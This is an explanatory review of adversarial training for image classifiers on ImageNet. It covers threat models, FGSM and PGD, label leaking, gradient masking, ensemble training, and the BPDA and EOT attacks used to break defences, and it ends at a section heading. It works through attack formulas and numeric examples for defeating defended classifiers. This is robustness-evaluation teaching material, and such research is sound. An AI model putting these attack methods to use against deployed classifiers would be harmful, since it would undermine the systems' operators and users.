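# Does adversarial training work at ImageNet scale? The evidence, and how to test robustness claims

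## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the question of scale

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training is one of the few defenses that have held up under serious testing. The developer repeatedly generates altered pictures designed to fool the network in its current state and trains it to label them correctly.

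Adversarial training first succeeded on small image sets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour photographs in ten classes). The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Since 2016, researchers have tried to find out whether adversarial training still works on ImageNet, and their answers have depended a good deal on how rigorously they tested it.

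Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give several reasons to study adversarial examples. Some systems face real attackers, such as spammers. Even where there are no attackers, a deliberate search may well find rare faults that random testing would miss. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. Adversarial examples are also of scientific interest because people cope with them far better than machines do, which suggests that the two reach their decisions differently.

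### What the attacker may do

A robustness claim needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues point out that a claim without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

The usual limit is a number, ε (epsilon), that caps the size of the perturbation as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 4/255, each colour value may change by up to 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

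A change of 4/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, is small for a single colour value, but it applies to every value at once. A 224×224 colour image, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Changing each of them by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1, and an ℓ1 length of about 2,361. The same change to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, has an ℓ2 length of about 0.87.

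The two norms also permit different perturbations. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one ImageNet network with an ℓ2 limit of 3. That limit rules out the full ℓ∞ perturbation above, whose ℓ2 length is twice as large. But it allows an attacker to change nine colour values from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids, because the ℓ2 length of that change is √9 = 3. Training against one kind of perturbation therefore does not guarantee robustness to the other.

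None of these limits describes a real attacker very well, as Carlini and colleagues concede. They defend the convention by arguing that it makes robustness precise enough to measure, and that a network which fails under small ℓp perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights, but definitions differ on whether the attacker can query the model. Some let the attacker submit images and read the scores, while *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) allows no queries at all. An attacker without access can still build adversarial examples on a different model and try them on the target, which is called a transfer attack. White-box tests are more informative, because a defence that survives a white-box attacker also survives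 a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because the design will not stay secret.

The attacker's goal also matters a lot on ImageNet. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network picks any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it picks a particular wrong class chosen in advance. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attacker has 999 acceptable outcomes, and some are very easy to reach, such as making the network mistake one breed of dog for a similar one. Kannan and colleagues thought such errors uninteresting and reported only targeted attacks on ImageNet. This choice is defensible, but it makes the attacker's job harder and the resulting accuracy higher, so targeted and untargeted scores should not be compared directly.

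Two scores recur throughout this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly after a specified attack has altered them.

### One gradient step, and many

Attacks and training both use the loss, L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ assigns a low probability to the true class y of image x. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image, and changes the image to increase the loss.

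Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest way of doing this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and sign() keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the most damaging change within an ℓ∞ limit of ε would be to move every colour value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. FGSM makes this move in a single step. It is an approximation, because real networks are only roughly linear near an image.

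Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each one. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any value that has strayed outside the allowed region to the nearest allowed value. The search begins at a random point within the region. PGD-20 means 20 such steps.

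Suppose three colour values in a clean image are 120, 64 and 254 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 4 and α = 2. Earlier steps have moved them to 123, 62 and 255, where the gradient is (0.8, −0.003, 0.2). Its signs are (+, −, +), so the raw step gives 125, 60 and 257. The projection then brings each value back within ε of its original and within the 0–255 scale. The first value must stay between 116 and 124, so 125 becomes 124. The second can go as low as 60, so it stays at 60. The third could rise to 258 under the ε limit, but the scale ends at 255, so 257 becomes 255.

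Given the same signs at the clean image, FGSM would have jumped to this point and stopped. PGD computes a new gradient there, and if the sign for the middle value has flipped, the next step moves that value from 60 back up to 62. PGD is the stronger attack because it can correct its course in this way. The sign function discards size, so the gradient entry of −0.003 moved its value as far as 0.8 moved its neighbour, but an entry of exactly zero would have left its value unchanged.

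### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues stated the aim of adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over labelled images. The objective is to find the weights that minimise the average loss when each image is given the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most. The attacker's problem is the inner maximisation, and the trainer's is the outer minimisation. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and repeats this with the next batch.

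Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST that random noise was a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on FGSM examples cut it to 17.9%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so training with noise seldom exposes the network to inputs that would fool it. The 17.9% error rate applies only to one-step attacks.

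A small value of the min-max objective would mean that no allowed perturbation does much harm, but nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues gave experimental evidence that PGD comes close. For individual images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that there could be isolated, far worse perturbations that gradient methods do not find.

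The evidence on the outer problem is also empirical. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient computed at the worst-case image is a valid direction for reducing the whole objective. Neural networks are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues did show that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

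They also found that robust classification needs a bigger network than ordinary classification. A simple boundary can separate two sets of points, but a boundary that keeps a whole box around each point on the correct side has to be much more complicated. Their smallest networks could learn the ordinary task, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image. All of these experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

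### What ImageNet adds

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation. Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training update. Kannan and colleagues give the rule of thumb that training with k attack steps takes about k times as long as normal training. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) also count the weight update, which makes the factor k + 1. On CIFAR-10, they measured 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven attack steps, a factor of 6.9, which is near both estimates.

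On CIFAR-10, that increases training time from half a day to four days. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10's 50,000, and each has 49 times as many colour values, so one pass through the data reads roughly 1,250 times as many numbers, and the attack steps then multiply the computation. The actual ratio of computation depends on the network, and ImageNet networks shrink their inputs early on, but the order of magnitude explains why few groups could attempt the experiment.

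Image size may also help the attacker directly. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every input by the attacker's limit, ε, in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by ε·m·n. If ε and m stay fixed as images grow, this change would be 49 times as large for a 224×224 image as for a CIFAR-10 image. The argument is only suggestive, because a network for large images can use smaller weights, and a larger image also contains more evidence about the right answer. Still, researchers have tended to test smaller perturbations on ImageNet. Croce and Hein, for example, tested ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255 on most of their CIFAR-10 networks and at 4/255 on ImageNet.

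The number of classes is easier to study, because CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 in 100 classes instead of ten. Shafahi and colleagues used PGD-20 to attack one network for each set, both trained with PGD-7. The CIFAR-10 network was one that Mądry and colleagues had released, and the CIFAR-100 network was one that Shafahi and colleagues trained themselves with code adopted from the same group:

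| Image set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.87% | 22.76% | 38% |

Some of the drop reflects a harder task, since clean accuracy falls too. But the ratio of robust to clean accuracy, shown in the last column, also falls. More classes mean more decision boundaries near any given image, and an untargeted attacker needs to cross only one. The comparison is imperfect because different groups trained the two networks. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, and having less data could explain part of the gap. ImageNet has around 1,280 images per class, which is between the two, and ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100.

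### How it became an open question

In early 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published attacks that defeated most of a group of recent defences. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues withstood the attacks. But Athalye and his co-authors cautioned that adversarial retraining had "been shown to be difficult at ImageNet scale", and that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other norms.

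For the remark about ImageNet, they cited *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had tried training on multi-step examples and "were unable to gain any benefits out of it". They said the procedure took a lot of computation and guessed that much larger models might be necessary. So the evidence that this was "difficult" was a negative result reported in a few sentences of a paper mostly about one-step attacks. It also came before Mądry and colleagues published their version of multi-step training, which used random starting points.

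In March 2018 Kannan and colleagues described whether the defence remains effective on ImageNet as "an important open scientific question", credited the question to Athalye and his co-authors, and wrote that their own experiments gave a "conclusive answer". They paraphrased the earlier wording, "shown to be difficult", as "has not been shown to scale". The paraphrase mentions only missing evidence and drops the implication that an attempt had gone badly, so it makes the problem sound more like an untried experiment than it was.

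Kannan and colleagues also wrote that the method of Mądry and colleagues was the only one of its kind that Athalye's group had been unable to break. This matches the first two versions of the Athalye paper, so they were presumably working from one of those. In the third version, however, Athalye's group examined nine defences and broke seven, one of them only partially, but could not break the other two. The revision does not affect the question about ImageNet.

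### Why a failed attack proves little

To judge whether adversarial training works, we need to know the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. A successful attack on an image proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because another attack might find one. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) also treats it as one. The true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from zero to the measured figure.

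Ordinary accuracy measured on a random sample of test images may be too high or too low, and these errors average out. Robust accuracy measured with an attack errs only upward, because the attack can miss adversarial examples. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) formalize this in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Let L be the average loss under the worst allowed perturbations and L̂ the average loss under the perturbations that a given attack finds. L̂ cannot exceed L, and they call the difference, L − L̂, the model's obscurity to that attack. A good score can mean that few adversarial examples exist, or that obscurity is high and the attack missed them. One common cause of high obscurity is gradient masking, where the network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, so PGD moves in unhelpful directions or not at all.

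The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows a mild form of the problem. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Croce and Hein later ran a combination of four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network from the same group and got 44.04%, compared with the previously reported 47.04%. (Their clean accuracy of 87.14% suggests a slightly different set of weights.) FGSM, the weakest attack, had therefore overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points, and successively stronger attacks made less and less difference. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that an even stronger attack wouldn't lower accuracy further.

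Uesato and colleagues found the severe form in an ImageNet defence that passes each image through a denoising network before classifying it. The defence had kept 75% accuracy at ε = 2/255 under the attack used in its original evaluation. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%. It needs no gradients, because it estimates a useful direction by comparing the loss at randomly chosen nearby points. No one could have told from the 75% figure alone that the defence would fail.

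Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, while experiments can show only that certain attacks failed. A guaranteed lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof, called a certificate. Kannan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that certificates either did not extend to networks of ImageNet size or gave tight bounds only for networks trained to be easy to certify. Researchers therefore had to rely on experiments. According to *RobustBench* (2020), a paper introducing a public ranking of robust models, evaluation is often error-prone and tends to overestimate robustness.

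Every claim about adversarial training on ImageNet thus raises two questions. Does the method scale, so that a network with 1,000 classes can be trained with a feasible amount of compute and keep a useful share of its accuracy under attack? And can a reader trust the reported result?

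## Training on one-step attacks

Kurakin and colleagues made the first attempt at adversarial training on ImageNet in 2016, using one-step attacks because they require little computation. They trained Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network of the time, on 50 machines, each handling 32 images per update. In each batch of 32, they replaced 16 images with adversarial versions computed against the network's current weights. A run lasted about 150,000 updates, or 187 passes through the training set.

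Their preferred attack was a variant of FGSM. Instead of raising the loss for the true class, the attacker takes the class that the network rates least likely, y_LL, and moves the image one step towards it:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss, this time for a wrong class.

Networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε for each image, at random between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. They also gave each adversarial image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so adversarial images made up about 23% of the total weight in the loss.

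| Attack at ε = 16 | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| 20 steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 20 steps away from the true class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

One-step training raised accuracy on one-step examples by 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. It raised accuracy by 0.8 points against an attack that takes 20 smaller steps towards the same kind of target. The attack in the last row evidently worked badly, since the attack in the row above fooled both networks on more than 98% of images. The last row is therefore weak evidence about either network.

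The good result also looks suspicious in retrospect, because the adversarially trained network was no less accurate on one-step examples when the perturbation was eight times as large. Its accuracy was 73.5% at ε = 2 and 73.9% at ε = 16.

### The attempt with iterative examples

Kurakin and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to train on iterative examples and also saw a significant loss of clean accuracy, but they published no figures for this attempt. When 16 of the 32 images in a batch are adversarial, one-step training takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, and 20-step training takes about 11 times as much.

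Their suggestion that the models were too small had some indirect support. They trained networks with half to twice the usual number of filters in each layer, all on one-step examples. Larger networks kept a larger share of their clean accuracy under attack. With twice the usual number of filters, accuracy on one-step examples nearly equalled clean accuracy. The trend was less regular for iterative examples, on which no network came close to its clean accuracy.

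Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, later found another likely cause. Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the current batch, and Kurakin and colleagues had recommended putting clean and adversarial images in the same batch. Xie and Yuille trained a different network, ResNet-152, on 30-step attacks at ε = 16 and tested it with a 2,000-step targeted attack. Accuracy was 20.9% after training on both kinds of image and 39.2% after training on adversarial images alone. Training on both kinds with separate averages for each gave 38.3%, so the shared averages were the main problem.

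Deeper networks also did better in these experiments, as Kurakin and colleagues had guessed. But even the mixed recipe reached 20.9%, so mixing cannot fully explain why the 2016 attempt gained nothing. Another difference is that Xie and Yuille started most of their training attacks from a random point, whereas Kurakin and colleagues started their iterative attacks from the clean image.

Kurakin and colleagues compared training on mixed batches with training on all-adversarial ones, but they used only one-step attacks in both training and testing. The two methods scored almost the same at ε = 16 (75.4% and 75.8%), and mixed batches gave 1.3 points more clean accuracy, so keeping the clean images was sensible on that evidence.

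### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with ordinary FGSM, it correctly classified 87.0% of FGSM examples at ε = 16, compared with 76.6% of clean images. A working attack should not make images easier to classify, but this one did. They named the effect label leaking.

Their explanation starts from FGSM's use of the true label. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the true class, so the resulting pattern of plus and minus signs depends partly on that class. During training, the network receives many of these patterns, each paired with the right answer. The patterns also come from the network's own gradients, so changing the weights alters both the patterns and the network's response to them. Training can therefore produce a network that gives each class a recognisable pattern and classifies by that pattern instead of the picture. When an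 evaluator later runs FGSM with the true labels, the attack adds the correct class's pattern to each image. The network does worse on clean images because they lack this pattern.

Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attacker used the true label, and incorrectly when the attacker did not. They found that leaking disappeared with attacks that do not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because the perturbations these produce are less predictable. They also found leaked labels in the earlier MNIST network of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, but for at most 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to have stood out.

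He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the idea directly on CIFAR-10. They took networks that had lost their robustness during FGSM training, gave each image a random label, built the FGSM perturbation from that label, and checked whether the network predicted that label. Chance agreement is 10%, and a working attack should lower it, because the perturbation moves the image away from the label. Agreement instead exceeded 90% for a network trained at ε = 16/255 and was about 40% for one trained at 8/255. In another test at 8/255, they removed a single channel from the network's first layer. Accuracy on FGSM examples fell from 99.3% to 13.0% while clean accuracy hardly changed, which shows that the network had relied mainly on that channel to decode the perturbation.

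Reading the label from the perturbation may not fully explain high accuracy on one-step attacks. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained with the least-likely-class attack, which doesn't use true labels to compute perturbations. The network still scored higher on FGSM examples at ε = 16 (95.2%) than on clean images (92.3%). The paper suggests overshooting by FGSM as a possible cause. In similar networks, the gradient had turned slightly against its original direction by the time the perturbation reached between about 1 and 3 on the 0–255 pixel scale, so moving further in the original direction lowered the loss.

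Kurakin and colleagues recommended that evaluators compute one-step attacks from the network's predicted label instead of the true label. This prevents the attack from revealing the true label, but a one-step attack can still be weak for other reasons.

### How one-step training weakens the attack

The 73.9% in the table came from the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label, so label leaking could not explain it away. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that it was misleading all the same. (Goodfellow was also an author, so two of the three people behind the 2016 result helped to overturn it.)

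Their argument begins with what one-step training minimises, which is the loss on the one-step example, x_adv, and not the loss on the worst allowed perturbation. The training loss can become small in two ways. The first is real robustness, where no perturbation within ε raises the loss much. In the second,

L(θ, x_adv, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The training objective is equally low whether the network is robust or the one-step attack just fails to find the harmful perturbations that exist. Minimizing it therefore does not favor real robustness.

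A one-step attack is easy to mislead because it computes the gradient only once, at the clean image, and keeps only its sign. For example, raising one colour value by 16 might greatly increase the loss, while lowering it by 16 would leave the loss unchanged. If the loss dips slightly just above the clean value before it climbs, the gradient at the clean value is negative, so FGSM lowers the value by 16 and the loss doesn't increase. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the 2016 network's loss around individual images and found sharp curvature of this kind close to them.

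They also measured the effect on 1,000 test images. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack achieved, compared with 7% on the 2016 network. The 2016 network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but they no longer pointed in a useful direction for the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish this kind of gradient masking, which a network learns in training, from the kind caused by the defence's design.

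Transfer attacks revealed the problem. The 2016 network had a 26.6% error rate on one-step perturbations computed on the network itself, but 36.3% on those computed on an ordinary Inception v4. An attacker with full access to the network thus did worse than one without it. Perturbations from the 2016 network were also weaker against other networks, causing a 31.1% error rate on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3. If training had only made the network more resistant, its perturbations should still have worked about as well against other networks.

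Tramèr and colleagues then designed an attack that begins with a random step, to get away from the misleading region before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ − (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′ L(θ, x′, y_LL))

With ε = 16 and α = 8, each colour value moves 8 up or down at random and then 8 in the direction that the new gradient indicates. Where the two moves agree, the value has moved by 16. Where they disagree, it is back where it started, which happens for about half the values. The attack therefore wastes about half of its allowance, and it still computes only one gradient. Here are its error rates beside those of the plain one-step attack and an attack with two gradient steps:

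| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | The 2016 one-step-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The random step cut the 2016 network's accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%. A second gradient step helped the attack more than a random step on the ordinary network but less on the 2016 network, which means that the 2016 network's gradient at the clean image was less useful to the attacker than a random direction.

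Mądry and colleagues saw a similar failure on smaller images. Networks they trained on FGSM examples at large ε had no robustness to PGD. At small ε, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM found much the same examples as PGD. The limit of 16/255 in these ImageNet experiments is four times the 4/255 that Croce and Hein later used, so the experiments were a particularly hard test of one-step training.

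Adding the random step to training did not solve the problem at first. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way scored over 90% on the randomised one-step attack but 18.0% on PGD-20. According to *SORA* (2026), random starts can prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden form of this failure, but researchers did not find this until 2020.

### Borrowing examples from other networks

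One-step training goes wrong because the network being trained also determines how strong the attack is. Tramèr and colleagues considered using a stronger attack, which takes much more computation, or taking adversarial examples from other networks, which the training cannot change. They chose the second approach and called it ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, they randomly picked either the current network or one of two or three fixed, pretrained networks. They computed one-step perturbations on the network they picked and trained the current network on the resulting images.

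The aim was robustness to black-box attacks only, which earlier results from Kurakin and colleagues suggested was achievable. At ε = 16, 56–58% of the FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a second copy, but only 13–15% of iterative least-likely-class examples did. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that their network had some indirect protection against black-box attackers, because the iterative attacks that broke it seemed to transfer badly.

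Tramèr and colleagues tested their networks with 20 transfer attacks built on three networks they had not used in training. Under the most damaging of these attacks, an ordinary Inception v3 kept 48.8% accuracy, the 2016 network 59.2%, and the best ensemble-trained Inception v3 66.6%. A larger ensemble-trained network, Inception ResNet v2, kept 73.0%. Ensemble training also reduced gradient masking. On the best ensemble-trained Inception v3, the one-step attack achieved 18% of the iterative attack's loss, close to the figure for an ordinary network. Ensemble training did not improve white-box robustness. Kannan and colleagues later listed its accuracy under white-box attack as 1.3%, compared with 1.5% for the 2016 method.

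The larger network also did well in a public competition at the NIPS 2017 conference, where entrants' attacks had no access to the defending models. It came first of 70 defences in the first round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on deliberately easy images. The defence that won the final round had the same average, but its accuracy fell as low as 11.8% against some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly perturbed images before passing them to the ensemble-trained network.

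Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the error that a new black-box attack could cause, provided that the attack is not "much stronger" on average than the ones used in training. An attacker need not meet that condition. In March 2018, Kannan and colleagues generated an iterative attack from a network that they had trained on multi-step examples with their own method, adversarial logit pairing. The attack reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. They attributed its strength to the source network's multi-step training, which no source in the earlier tests had received. This is plausible, though they did not isolate the cause. The low transfer rates of 2016 applied to pairs of ordinary networks, and iterative attacks could transfer well from a different source.

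Later attacks lowered these figures further. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that a newer transfer attack had cut their most robust network's accuracy to 22%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports attack success rates of 82.5% to 90.0% against three ensemble-trained networks, using examples built on Inception v3 and v4. Ensemble training makes transfer attacks harder, but the original 66.6% and 73.0% were far above the networks' accuracy against better attacks.

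### What "difficult at ImageNet scale" rested on

By early 2018 there was strong evidence that one-step training on ImageNet failed against multi-step attacks. The only evidence on multi-step training was still the 2016 attempt. Tramèr and colleagues had also called earlier efforts to scale up white-box robustness "unsuccessful", but they cited only the 2016 paper. Their own results could not settle whether multi-step training worked, because they trained on one-step examples. They also aimed only at black-box robustness, so Athalye and colleagues left their work out of their tests.

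Tramèr and colleagues argued that success on MNIST may be weak evidence about ImageNet. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a network can become robust without adversarial training by rounding each pixel to black or white, which removes most small perturbations. This doesn't work on photographs. The argument is reasonable for MNIST, but Mądry and colleagues had also obtained substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, which consists of colour photographs.

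The evidence that multi-step training was difficult at this scale therefore came from one attempt, which used neither the random starts nor the all-adversarial batches of Mądry and colleagues. Nobody had yet published a test of their method on ImageNet.

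## Nine defences tested by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner

The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 13 papers on defences against adversarial examples. Nine of them claimed white-box robustness without a certificate, and Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine. They found that seven depended on gradients that misled the attacker or gave no direction. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The two they could not break were both versions of adversarial training.

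Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested each defence with the image set, norm and perturbation limit its designers had chosen. If a defence used randomness, the attacker knew the probabilities but not the outcome of any draw. The attacks ran until they converged, which took 100 to 10,000 gradient steps. In a conference talk, Athalye and colleagues said they had first reproduced the original results with the original attacks, and had shown their findings to the designers.

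On ImageNet, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used 1,000 random test images and gave each one a random target class. Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, so the ImageNet results are conservative estimates of how vulnerable the defences are.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

PGD works only if the gradient shows which way to move. Athalye and colleagues say a defence has obfuscated gradients when its design removes this information, and they describe three kinds.

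Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because part of the defence is not differentiable. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At 0.7 the row changes abruptly, so there is no gradient.

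Gradients can also shatter when every operation is differentiable. One of the nine papers proposed detecting adversarial examples by their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours inside the network. An attacker can differentiate the distance to the current neighbours, but the neighbours change as the attacker alters the image, so the gradient is a poor guide.

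Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness when they classify an image. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), for example, randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero on every run and is more likely to keep the large ones. Each gradient is therefore computed on a slightly different network from the one that will classify the image on the next run.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long loop before classification, because the chain rule multiplies one factor for each step of the loop. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, about 0.00003 of it is left (0.9¹⁰⁰), and if each step enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, uses such a loop to replace each image with a nearby one to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Its designers dismissed an attack on the whole system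 because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required.

### Replacing the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to deal with shattered gradients. Let f(x) be the classifier's loss on image x, and let g be a preprocessor that alters the image first. The defended network's loss is then f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient is the gradient of f at g(x) multiplied by the derivative of g. If g rounds colour values, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient of the defended network's loss is too.

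But a preprocessor has to leave the picture recognisable, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns x unchanged has a derivative of 1, and BPDA uses this in place of the derivative of g:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker runs the real defence forwards, computes the plain classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image.

Suppose that g rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. One value in the picture is 110, so the classifier receives 96, and a higher input would raise the loss. The true gradient with respect to the picture's value is zero, because 109 and 111 also round to 96, so PGD leaves the value alone. With BPDA, the attacker takes the gradient at 96, finds that it is positive, and raises the picture's value one unit at a time. At 111 the classifier still receives 96, but at 112 it receives 128, so a change of 2 in the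 picture changes the classifier's input by 32.

This will not work for every value. With a limit of 4, a value of 100 can reach only 104, which still rounds to 96. If colour values are spread evenly over the scale, 4 in every 32 are close enough to the next threshold to cross it, and each crossing changes the classifier's input by 32. The average change is 4/32 × 32 = 4, the same as without rounding. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere but an average slope of 1 over the whole scale, which is why treating it as the identity gives a useful direction.

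The attacker must make this replacement only on the backward pass. In the example, an attacker who also ignored rounding on the forward pass would compute the gradient at 112 when the classifier receives 128. Athalye and colleagues found that making the replacement on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding. Because each step uses a slightly wrong gradient, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

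The identity is only one possible stand-in. A thermometer code looks nothing like the original colour value, so there Athalye and colleagues used

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

where l is the number of levels and k is the position in the row. This function is zero until x passes the k-th threshold and then rises steadily. Rounding it up gives the thermometer code exactly. (The paper has it rounded down, presumably by mistake, since that would turn every entry below 1 into 0.) When x is 0.66, the first six entries have a slope of 1 and pass the gradient back to the image, while the other four have a slope of 0.

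### Averaging over randomness

For defences that transform the image at random, Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that Athalye and others had published the year before. The attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the transformations that the defence might choose. If the defence chooses transformation t with probability pₜ, the average is the sum of pₜ · f(t(x)) over all t. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

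∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

The attacker can therefore draw a few transformations at random, compute the gradient through each, and average the results. Drawing new transformations at every step keeps the perturbation from fitting one particular set.

Suppose the gradient for one colour value is +0.4 under 70% of the transformations and −0.2 under the other 30%. The expected gradient is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.22, so the attacker should increase the value. With one draw, the attacker will move it the wrong way 30% of the time. With ten draws, the average has the wrong sign only if at least seven are negative, which happens about 1% of the time. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step against SAP.

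### Searching among images the defence leaves alone

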